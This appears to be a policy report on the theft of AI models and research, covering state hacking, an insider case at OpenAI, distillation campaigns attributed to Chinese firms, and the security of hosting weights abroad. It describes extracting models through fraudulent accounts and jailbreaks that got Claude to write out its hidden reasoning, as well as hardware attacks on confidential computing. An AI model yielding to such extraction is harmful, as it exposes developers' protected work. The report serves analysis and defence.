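In February 2026 Google reported that it had not observed state hacking groups directly attacking leading AI models or generative AI products. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was warning that a range of attackers, from state spies to extortion gangs, had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models in the second quarter of the year. The press coverage gives no count of victims to show how large the increase was.

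The main state-linked example is UNC6508, a Chinese state actor that specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America, according to *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026). Google uses the prefix "UNC" for activity it has not yet tied to an established group.

Earlier coverage makes AI look less central to the campaign. Reuters' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S., Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* dates the campaign from September 2023 to November 2025 and lists AI among the group's interests, alongside defence intelligence, military strategy in the Indo-Pacific, unmanned vehicles, cyber warfare and medical research. The victims CyberScoop describes were clinical providers, academic medical centres and US military health institutions. The group seems more likely to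 have been collecting medical and military research, and taking AI work when it found it, than to have set out to steal AI.

UNC6508's victims were research institutions rather than AI developers, so its campaign doesn't contradict Google's February statement. A hospital's diagnostic model may still be worth stealing, and a hospital is probably much easier to break into than OpenAI. The hackers hardly needed malware to get data out. CyberScoop reports that they abused the victims' domain compliance rules, which are administrative settings, and routed traffic through American internet addresses to make it look ordinary.

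Google has not said publicly how close the group is to the Chinese government, or who gives it orders. Coker calls it a "nation-state actor", while Reuters calls it "Chinese-linked", which could mean a much weaker tie to the government. Google presumably has technical evidence that it can't publish without helping the hackers hide. It sells security services, so it has a commercial interest in people taking the threat seriously, but that alone is no reason to think it is wrong.

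Criminals have taken at least one complete model. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, in which attackers stole drug research and a proprietary AI model from a healthcare organisation and demanded a ransom. Other attackers took source code, prompts and model scripts from a company that generates media with AI. Google named no state in either case. A government could buy stolen material from a gang like this without having ordered the theft, and the break-in would look the same to investigators.

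The summary of the NSA, CISA and FBI's September advisory on distillation (2026) does not accuse China of hacking into an AI developer. Lyngaas's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* covers both the advisory and Google's warning about hackers, and a hurried reader could easily take them for one accusation.

Numbers about Chinese hacking also get inflated as people repeat them. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, told Congress in 2023 that China's hackers outnumbered the FBI's cyber staff by at least 50 to 1. The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) makes the comparison with the entire US cybersecurity workforce instead, which is vastly larger. Wray's estimate covered all of China's hackers and doesn't show how many of them work on AI.

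### The recording device at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The recorder's contents were encrypted. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments.

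On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Security cameras had recorded him on several dates near the meeting room, which he was not authorized to use. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that he faces one count of intercepting oral communications and pleaded not guilty on 6 November. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A judge had ordered him held as a flight risk, but he was free on bond by 25 November (Combs, 2026, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*).

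Despite that headline, Alfozan has not been charged with spying, and the complaint does not allege it. In a court filing quoted by Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he might have wanted to "enrich himself", to aid a foreign government, or both. They added that the investigation could lead to more serious charges.

Prosecutors have, however, described several contacts with Saudi Arabia. They say Alfozan was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI project in the kingdom. Alfozan had booked his family one-way tickets home for 12 October. According to 凤凰网, prosecutors say the Saudi government originally paid for his wife's and son's tickets, and that after the airline cancelled the flight, a member of the Saudi military booked them seats to Qatar. His lawyers reply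 that this man is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to return.

These contacts would matter a good deal if investigators could connect them to the recorder, but so far the public evidence doesn't. The royal may simply have wanted to hire an OpenAI engineer, and even the government-paid tickets would show only that the government helped the family travel, not that it knew about the device. But an engineer who only wanted a better job had little obvious need for a hidden microphone. The recording could have served his own business plans, as prosecutors suggest, or a foreign customer.

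Unlike the espionage charges against Ding, the wiretapping charge against Alfozan does not require prosecutors to prove anything about a foreign government. They need to prove only that Alfozan deliberately used the device, or tried to use it, to intercept private conversations, so a conviction would not establish whether Saudi Arabia was involved.

### Accusations against the United States

China makes similar accusations against the United States. In September 2022 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center said the NSA had broken into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does aerospace and military research, and stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data. In December 2024 another Chinese agency accused US intelligence of hacking two technology organisations to steal trade secrets. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the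 centre that keeps China's standard time. None of the three accusations is about an AI model.

Much of the evidence China published about the university resembles what Western security companies publish about Chinese groups. Investigators pointed to hacking tools resembling known NSA tools, and to attacks that took place during American working hours and stopped on American holidays. Someone who accepts this kind of reasoning from Google has no principled reason to dismiss it when it comes from the Chinese government. But some NSA tools had leaked by 2017, so other hackers could have used them, and few outsiders can check the underlying data.

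There is better evidence that the NSA took source code from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. In March 2014 the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. The documents described an operation code-named Shotgiant, in which the NSA entered Huawei's networks, read executives' communications and obtained source code for some of its products. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to exploit Huawei equipment to spy on the countries that bought it.

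This is the clearest case of state direction in the set because the documents came from the agency that ran the operation. The code was for telecoms equipment, but Wang's alleged theft from Apple also involved source code.

The US government answered that it spies for national security and does not pass what it collects to American companies. China and the United States seemed to accept a distinction like this in 2015, when each promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The distinction matters because a company loses more when a competitor gets its code than when an intelligence agency does. But the American definition of economic espionage does not include this distinction, so it would cover a Chinese agency that stole a US company's code only to look for military links. It would not cover the same conduct by the NSA, because the statute exempts otherwise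 lawful activity by US government bodies.

### Why the public record is skewed

Most of the known insiders used access that an employer had given them. They usually took source code, designs or research data, which are small enough to fit on a laptop or in a cloud account. This does not mean that thieves do not want model weights, because the public record can lag behind thefts by years. Zhang took his files in 2018 and Wang allegedly took his by then, when self-driving cars were among the most valuable uses of AI. Wang's indictment became public five years later, and Lee's final judgment came four years after his last leak. If cases continue to take this long, thefts from today's leading developers may not become public until about 2030.

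The cases that become public are those in which someone was caught, often through carelessness. Zhang carried hardware out past cameras, and the device at OpenAI was hidden in toilet paper. A competent intelligence service would leave less evidence, so the public record probably overrepresents careless individuals relative to professional operations.

Victims often keep quiet as well. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That may have been correct, but no outside investigator could check. Governments disclose even less. The Cipher Brief cites testimony by Wray that the FBI had about 2,000 active investigations into Chinese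 espionage of all kinds, but only a handful of AI cases have reached court.

Prosecutors' choices also distort the record. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme to find and prosecute theft and espionage that benefited China. *MIT Technology Review* examined its known cases in 2021 and found that almost 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, which is partly to be expected in a programme about China. It also found that only about a quarter of those charged had been convicted, but this makes the programme look worse than it was, because some cases were still open and some defendants were abroad. The department ended the initiative, saying that it had found no bias in the prosecutions but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

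A department that looks for Chinese thieves will find more of them than of any others, whatever its motives. An engineer who takes files to an American rival is more likely to face only a civil suit or no case at all, and the United States does not try its own intelligence officers for hacking Huawei. The number of known cases per country therefore can't show how much each country steals.

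## Is training on a rival's model outputs theft, and do states direct it?

In the largest accusations of 2026, American developers say that Chinese companies used accounts under false names to question American models many millions of times, then trained their own models on the answers. The accusations involve no break-in or insider. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation, and developers everywhere use it, usually with permission. The dispute is therefore mostly about how the Chinese companies got access and whether their government was involved. The US agencies that investigated say only that the Chinese government was probably aware.

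### How distillation works

A developer starts with its own model, called the student, which has already learned language from a large body of text. The developer writes prompts in areas where the student is weak, such as debugging a program, and sends them to a stronger model, called the teacher. It discards the teacher's bad answers and trains the student on the remaining pairs of prompts and answers, adjusting the student's weights to give a higher probability to each successive word-piece of the teacher's answer. After training on enough pairs, the student handles new prompts much as the teacher does.

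A developer that owns both models can also show the student the probability the teacher gave to every other possible word-piece, which is far more informative than the text alone. An outside customer usually gets only the text, so a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step working it writes before answering, is especially valuable to a distiller. It shows the student how to reach an answer.

The teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that had Claude, Anthropic's model, grade answers against a rubric. The student model can then learn from grades on its own answers, so it doesn't have to imitate the teacher's.

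Someone who copies a model's weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, requires a decent model to begin with, plus chips and engineers, and produces an approximation. The White House has conceded that distilled models do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

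Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distilling a leading model can help the student model acquire dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about either subject. Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. This is expected, because some of them are filters that run on Anthropic's servers, and a distiller has no reason to keep answers in which Claude refused to help.

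### The accusations in order

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it sent a memo on the subject, aimed mainly at DeepSeek, to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Yusuf Mahmood cited the memo when he testified there in April.

Anthropic said on 23 February that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these exchanges, and DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, for about 150,000, or 1%.

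The White House added its own accusations on 23 April in a memorandum, NSTM-4, by Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", as quoted by Asia Times, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. He was describing people who logged in to a service and misused it, though the Washington Examiner described this as "cracking into" American networks.

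Kratsios promised to share information with American developers, help them develop good defences and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, noted that the government had committed to exploring measures but not to taking any.

Soon afterwards the State Department sent a cable telling US diplomats around the world to raise the matter with foreign governments. Reuters saw the cable, and a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai cites the Reuters report as evidence that Washington was turning a domestic policy agenda into a diplomatic one. TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* noted that the cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, whereas the White House had accused China in more general terms.

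In June, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed government accusation on 8 September, in joint advisory AA26-251A. They named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024. They listed the American models that each company had allegedly used and called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development.

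Anthropic's own September report named seven companies. It left out StepFun and added the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI company SenseTime. The table compares the September figures with those from February.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
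| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | – |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

### How good is the evidence?

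Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns to particular companies with high confidence by matching internet addresses, payment methods and the technical data attached to requests. In February it said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, that the data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax's traffic fitted its public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

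This kind of evidence would convince most people if they could see it, but it is in Anthropic's logs, which outsiders can't check. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the accused companies compete with it, often at much lower prices, and it uses its findings to argue for the chip export controls it has long supported. None of this makes the findings false, and it would be strange to accuse Alibaba, a company listed in New York, on a hunch.

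The exchange counts need more caution than the attributions, because an exchange is not the same as a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and served or saved the replies. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which is unauthorised use but not distillation.

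The two Alibaba figures also look odd together. At most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges can have been in the June count, so at least 122 million were not. If the June count was complete, Alibaba made all of those in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Either the campaign grew sharply around the time that Anthropic denounced it, which would mean that public accusations don't deter much, or Anthropic later found a lot of traffic that it had missed, which would mean that the published totals depend heavily on how well Anthropic can detect the traffic.

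The agencies' advisory also has problems with its dates. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7, the oldest Claude model on the list, came out a month after R1. DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, so later versions may have benefited, but the original releases can't have been trained on the outputs of these three models.

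The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a licence that lets anyone use them, so learning from it doesn't require a false account. The agencies also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report, however, says that Moonshot mainly used Opus, a different line of Claude models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one that Z.ai abandoned. The agencies may have had another source, such as a reseller, but the two accounts don't corroborate each other on this point. This matters because Kimi K3 is the most impressive of the models in question.

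### Is it theft?

Distillation by itself is not theft. Anthropic distils its own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and calls the method "widely used and legitimate". It objects to covert extraction on an industrial scale without permission. It does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so these developers would have been breaking its rules whatever they used Claude for.

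Violating a developer's terms of service is normally a breach of contract. To prove misappropriation of a trade secret, the developer would also have to identify the secret, which is hard when it sells the model's outputs to the public. The Chinese companies could defend distillation as reverse engineering only if their access was lawful, and opening an account under a false identity is misrepresentation, which is an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. But using improper means is not misappropriation if the information obtained was never secret.

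The hidden chain of thought is the model output most likely to count as a trade secret. Anthropic encrypts it and gives customers only a summary, to stop competitors from training on it. Anthropic says that Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all tricked Claude into writing out the original. Whatever a developer could recover in court, this looks much more like misappropriation than collecting ordinary answers does, because Anthropic was taking real measures to keep the original secret.

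Some of the surrounding conduct is theft in the everyday sense. Many of the companies' requests went through resellers, which Anthropic accuses of opening accounts with stolen credit cards and using access keys stolen from its other customers. A developer that buys from such a reseller may know about this or may prefer not to ask. SenseTime was further removed from this conduct, since it allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors that had logged other people's conversations with Claude.

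Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent it conversations between their own models and users, including names, email addresses and company data. Most of those users had not chosen to share anything with Anthropic, so they also have a grievance.

American developers are in an awkward position to allege theft, because they built their models on other people's writing, often without asking. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. If developers may train a model on a novel without the novelist's consent, it is not obvious why they should need Anthropic's consent to train one on Claude's outputs. The best reply, which novelists may not fully accept, is that a distilled model competes directly with the original for the same customers, while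 a chatbot rarely replaces a particular novel.

### Does the Chinese state direct it?

The agencies say that the six companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the standard vocabulary of US intelligence, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80%. The agencies repeat the point in their attribution, but they don't explain how they know in either place. Intelligence agencies often can't explain such things without exposing a source, so the lack of explanation doesn't discredit the judgement, but readers have to take it on trust.

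Awareness is also a very low standard. By September 2026, OpenAI had been complaining publicly for a year and a half, and Chinese officials had answered the White House's accusation in April, so they almost certainly knew of the claims. If they believed the claims and did nothing, the campaigns since then would count as "tolerated". The agencies' phrase doesn't support any higher level of state involvement.

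Mahmood went further, telling the House committee that Chinese companies and "state-backed operatives" were stealing American AI, emboldened by a Communist Party "desperate to usurp American leadership". That would amount to at least encouragement by the party, but a motive and a general climate are not evidence about any particular campaign. Anthropic, which has seen the traffic, attributes the campaigns to the companies and does not claim that the state directed them.

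The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organisation, found a more concrete link to the state in Chinese technical papers, some of which describe ways to distil models without being detected. Much of that work comes from researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the defence industry or the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jamestown also reports that distilled models are used, or proposed for use, in surveillance and military operations. So parts of the Chinese state are interested in the technique and expect to benefit from it. The papers would show that the state directs the companies' campaigns only if something connected the researchers to those campaigns.

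Anthropic's report also contains evidence that suggests the state did not direct the distillation. Moonshot relayed requests to Claude from a user, probably affiliated with the PLA, who was analysing surveillance footage of one person. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside PLA facilities. DeepSeek relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police force. A government directing these operations would surely not have arranged for its military and police data to reach a company in San Francisco. Officials might have known about distillation in general without knowing about the relaying, but the episode looks like companies cutting corners, with little sign of state supervision.

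In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude for "censorship-safe" ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from such subjects. These prompts show that DeepSeek was complying with Chinese censorship, as every Chinese developer must, but they don't show who decided to use Claude for this purpose.

### What China and the companies answered

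Two Chinese ministries replied on 9 September with slightly inconsistent answers. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and said that China's AI development came from "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry also called the accusations groundless, but spent more effort defending distillation than denying it. A spokesperson called it a neutral technique and a common way for models to learn from one another, and accused Washington of trying to protect a monopoly in computing power and data, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies.

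The ministry made its best point, about double standards, when it said that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling large numbers of Chinese models. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks distillation is wrong in itself, but a weaker one to Anthropic, which objects to distillation without permission. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so an American company that distils R1 has DeepSeek's permission.

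Neither reply addressed the details. Stan (2026), in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, noted that the foreign ministry did not dispute any of the allegations about individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests. As of 10 September, Stan knew of no public rebuttal from the companies either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report carried by ABC News. Alibaba also did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company may have legal reasons to say nothing in the first two days.

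### How much of China's progress does it explain?

Anthropic wrote in February that the rapid advances of these companies depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The American agencies' phrase "critical core" is a stronger claim, but they infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those show how much the companies wanted the data but don't measure how much it improved their models.

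None of these disclosures measures the share. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about the advisory and Anthropic's figures. Measuring it properly would mean comparing versions of a model trained with and without the American outputs, which only the Chinese developers could do for their own models. Anthropic has done something similar in its own research and reports "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with tools) from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

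DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had turned small open models into good reasoners by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. By that standard, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek could have been useful but not decisive, while Moonshot's 23 million or Alibaba's 151 million could be plenty. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens before any fine-tuning, and ten billion tokens from American models would be less than a thousandth of that. Distillation can do a lot to improve a model that is already good, but the developer still has to build that model.

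The agencies also call DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's report said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but most people who quoted it didn't realise this.

Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day and MiniMax rushed to switch to a newer teacher model, which suggests that they find the data valuable. Distillation has probably saved these companies months of work, particularly on coding and reasoning, but they would probably be competitive without it. CSET (2026), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed to a debate in Washington over whether distillation is a major threat to national security or a manageable technical issue. The answer depends largely on what share of the models' capability comes from distillation, which nobody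 in that debate has been able to state.

ABC News also reported a stronger conclusion from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." That would be true of a company that only imitated, but a student model that learns from a teacher model's grades of its answers can find answers the teacher never gave. A developer that saves money on catching up can also spend it on original research.

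### Defences and what they cost honest users

The agencies recommend three defences to American developers: detecting the campaigns, sharing information about them and giving suspected distillers worse answers.

Detection relies on patterns, since a single prompt from a distiller usually looks harmless. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, subscribers who use far more than expected for their plan, and traffic on the scale of a large company. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, and tries to trace accounts to an organisation so it can ban them together.

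Many honest customers fit these patterns. A start-up whose product has just taken off will quickly hit its usage limits, and a researcher testing a model's safety may send it thousands of variations of the same prompt. Even a good detector would flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 23,750 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers. These numbers are invented, and a developer can do better by combining several signals, but it would still flag some honest customers.

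The harm from a false alarm depends on how the developer responds. A banned customer knows about the ban and can appeal. But the agencies recommend that developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the data they collect is less useful. This works only if the distiller doesn't notice, so an honest customer flagged by mistake won't notice either. Someone writing medical software could be using a model that the developer has secretly made worse. Anthropic says it wants countermeasures that do not degrade the product for legitimate customers, but nobody can guarantee that while the detector makes mistakes.

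Hiding the chain of thought makes stolen transcripts less useful, but it also prevents every customer from checking how the model reached its answer. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts on its programming interface from editing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a long conversation. Distillers used such edits to expose the reasoning, but a programmer might want to make them to correct a mistake.

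Sharing information should help because the companies spread their requests over many developers, cloud platforms and resellers, so no single one sees the whole campaign. But it also gives details about customers, including wrongly suspected ones, to companies those customers never dealt with. Identity checks raise a similar privacy problem. Anthropic can now require them when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

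The record so far suggests that defences mostly push distillers to other accounts or models. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly shifted to a second pool of accounts. Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's hacking abilities because the safeguards spoiled its results, and then turned to an older Claude model and to another American developer's best model, which it judged to be less well protected. So strong safeguards can work on one model, but a distiller can still learn from any other good model that lacks them. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a House bill that would add sanctions and a public list of offenders. A committee approved the bill the day before the White House memo.

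Uren doubts that the US government can do much about distillation, because it is a by-product of a large grey market. Professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China pay resellers for access to American models, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. The resellers can charge so little partly because they sell logs of their customers' conversations to Chinese developers. As long as ordinary people want Claude, resellers will have logs to sell. Uren thinks the export controls that the US government briefly placed on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models probably would have stopped Chinese distillation of them, but only because the controls effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

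## How do cross-border partnerships expose models and data?

A partner may get much more access to a model than a rival that distils it, which sees only what any customer sees. The partner may have a copy of the weights on its premises, daily contact with the engineers, or the instructions that the developer writes for the people who rate the model's answers. The owner shares these willingly, and misappropriation occurs if the partner later uses them in ways the contract forbids.

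No foreign state is publicly known to have obtained a leading model's weights through a partner. The concern is based on what partners could do, on leaks by people with authorised access, and on break-ins through suppliers.

| Partnership | What the partner receives | What it could copy | Most useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting in a foreign data centre | Machines that hold the weights and process users' requests | Weights and user data | Encryption keys that stay with the owner |
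| Joint venture | Designs, code and trained staff | Designs and methods, for use outside the venture | Keeping the newest technology out of the venture |
| Joint laboratory or university project | Discussions, unpublished results, sometimes code and data | Know-how | Separating the project from the company's own systems |
| Licence | The licensed weights or code | Everything licensed | Selling access to the model without handing over the file |
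| Data-labelling supplier | Model outputs, rating instructions, sometimes access to unreleased models | Feedback data and training priorities | Narrow, short-lived access |
| Software supplier | Access to the systems its product runs on | Whatever those systems hold | Keeping weights and research on separate systems |

### Joint ventures, laboratories and licences

A joint venture can transfer a lot of technology without anyone stealing it. In 2016 the American chipmaker AMD set up joint ventures with a Chinese consortium that included the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and licensed them processor designs. The ventures produced server chips under the name Hygon. In 2019 the US government restricted exports to AMD's Chinese partners, but the designs were already in China. AMD said that it had briefed US agencies beforehand and that none had objected.

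Owning part of a venture doesn't guarantee control of it either. The British chip designer Arm sold 51% of its Chinese business to local investors in 2018. Two years later the board voted to dismiss the unit's chief executive, Allen Wu, but he stayed for almost two more years because he held the company seal, which a Chinese company needs to make documents official. Arm's contract and board majority didn't help much. A developer would be wise to put into a venture only what it could accept losing.

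Joint laboratories mostly expose know-how. A company can lock up a weights file, but researchers in a joint laboratory have to talk to each other. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey some techniques, and it identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge.

A company with a laboratory abroad can choose what the laboratory works on and which systems its staff can use. The *New York Times* reported in January 2024 that Microsoft had excluded researchers at its Beijing laboratory from early access to GPT-4. Such restrictions make the research less useful to both sides. They may protect very little in ordinary university projects, because the researchers intend to publish their results anyway. They matter more when a company has lent the project its own code or data, or when the research is not yet public,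 as with the KAIST professor's lidar files.

Licensing a closed model to run on the customer's own machines is riskier because the customer gets the weights. Both leaks that RAND counted came from people with authorised access. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted it online within about a week. In 2024, Mistral's chief executive blamed the leak of its model on an "over-enthusiastic" employee of a customer.

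Mistral had watermarked that copy. Companies watermark a model by making small changes to each customer's copy, so that a leaked file can be traced to its source. This may deter a customer with a reputation to protect, but it does not stop a government from using a stolen copy in private. Governments therefore sometimes block a licence, as Britain did in 2022 with one from the University of Manchester.

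### Why hosting abroad is different

To answer a request, a chip needs the model's weights in its memory. A developer that runs its model in Abu Dhabi therefore has to send a copy of the weights there.

Developers host models abroad for electricity, money and customers, some of whom, especially governments, want their data to stay in the country. Speed is seldom a good reason, because light in a fibre-optic cable takes only a little over a tenth of a second to travel from the eastern United States to the Gulf and back, while a model often spends several seconds on an answer.

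Encryption protects the weights in transit and on disk, but ordinary chips must decrypt them to calculate with them. Confidential computing is the main attempt to protect the weights during this step. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory and uses a secret key to sign a statement of which software it is running. The remote owner checks the statement before sending the key that unlocks the weights. A technician who copies the disk or taps the memory should get only encrypted data. Google already sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on customers' premises with this kind of protection.

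*AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures to improve AI security, and a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold the weights eighth. Neither defence is finished. In October 2025 American researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to spy on the connection between a processor and its memory. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use these to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips as well. The manufacturers generally say that these features are not meant to stop someone with physical access to the machine, which a foreign host has.

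Limiting how fast data can leave a site also works less well there. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A thief could send them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, but would need more than 18 days at a hundredth of that speed, which gives a security team a good chance of noticing the transfer. The team has much less chance of noticing if someone carries the data out of the building on a drive.

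A foreign site also gives more people access to the building. Local technicians replace failed parts, guards let visitors in, and contractors may have worked there before the servers arrived. The developer didn't vet most of these people and may not be allowed to. Supervising them is also hard. ProPublica reported in 2025 that Microsoft had let engineers in China help maintain US Defense Department cloud systems under the supervision of American "digital escorts," who often lacked the skill to tell what the engineers were doing. Microsoft then stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

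The host country's law applies too. Its police can enter the building, its courts can order a local company to open a door, and its immigration officials decide whether the foreign staff can stay.

How much this adds to the total risk depends on the other sites. In a hypothetical case where a developer has ten sites, each with an independent 1% chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 9.6%. Adding an eleventh site with a 5% chance raises it to about 14%. One badly protected site matters so much because a thief needs only one copy.

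### Microsoft and G42

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is closely tied to the Emirati state because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser. But American officials worried mainly about China.

The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42's work with Chinese companies, including Huawei. Officials feared that American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42. In January 2024 the chairman of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. G42 denied the committee's claims and said it was removing Chinese hardware. Its investment fund sold its shares in Chinese companies.

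In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 for a minority stake. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. The American company was the investor in this deal, and the board seat gave it a view into G42. The usual fear about equity stakes is that the investor will learn too much about the company it invests in.

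The two companies also signed a binding security agreement worked out with both governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations, and the agreement set rules for physical security, cybersecurity and checks on customers. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could use arbitration in London to seek financial penalties for a breach. He also said a later phase might involve moving model weights to the Emirates. There was not yet a good way to encrypt weights during use, so Microsoft was considering keeping them in a physically separate, restricted part of the data centre.

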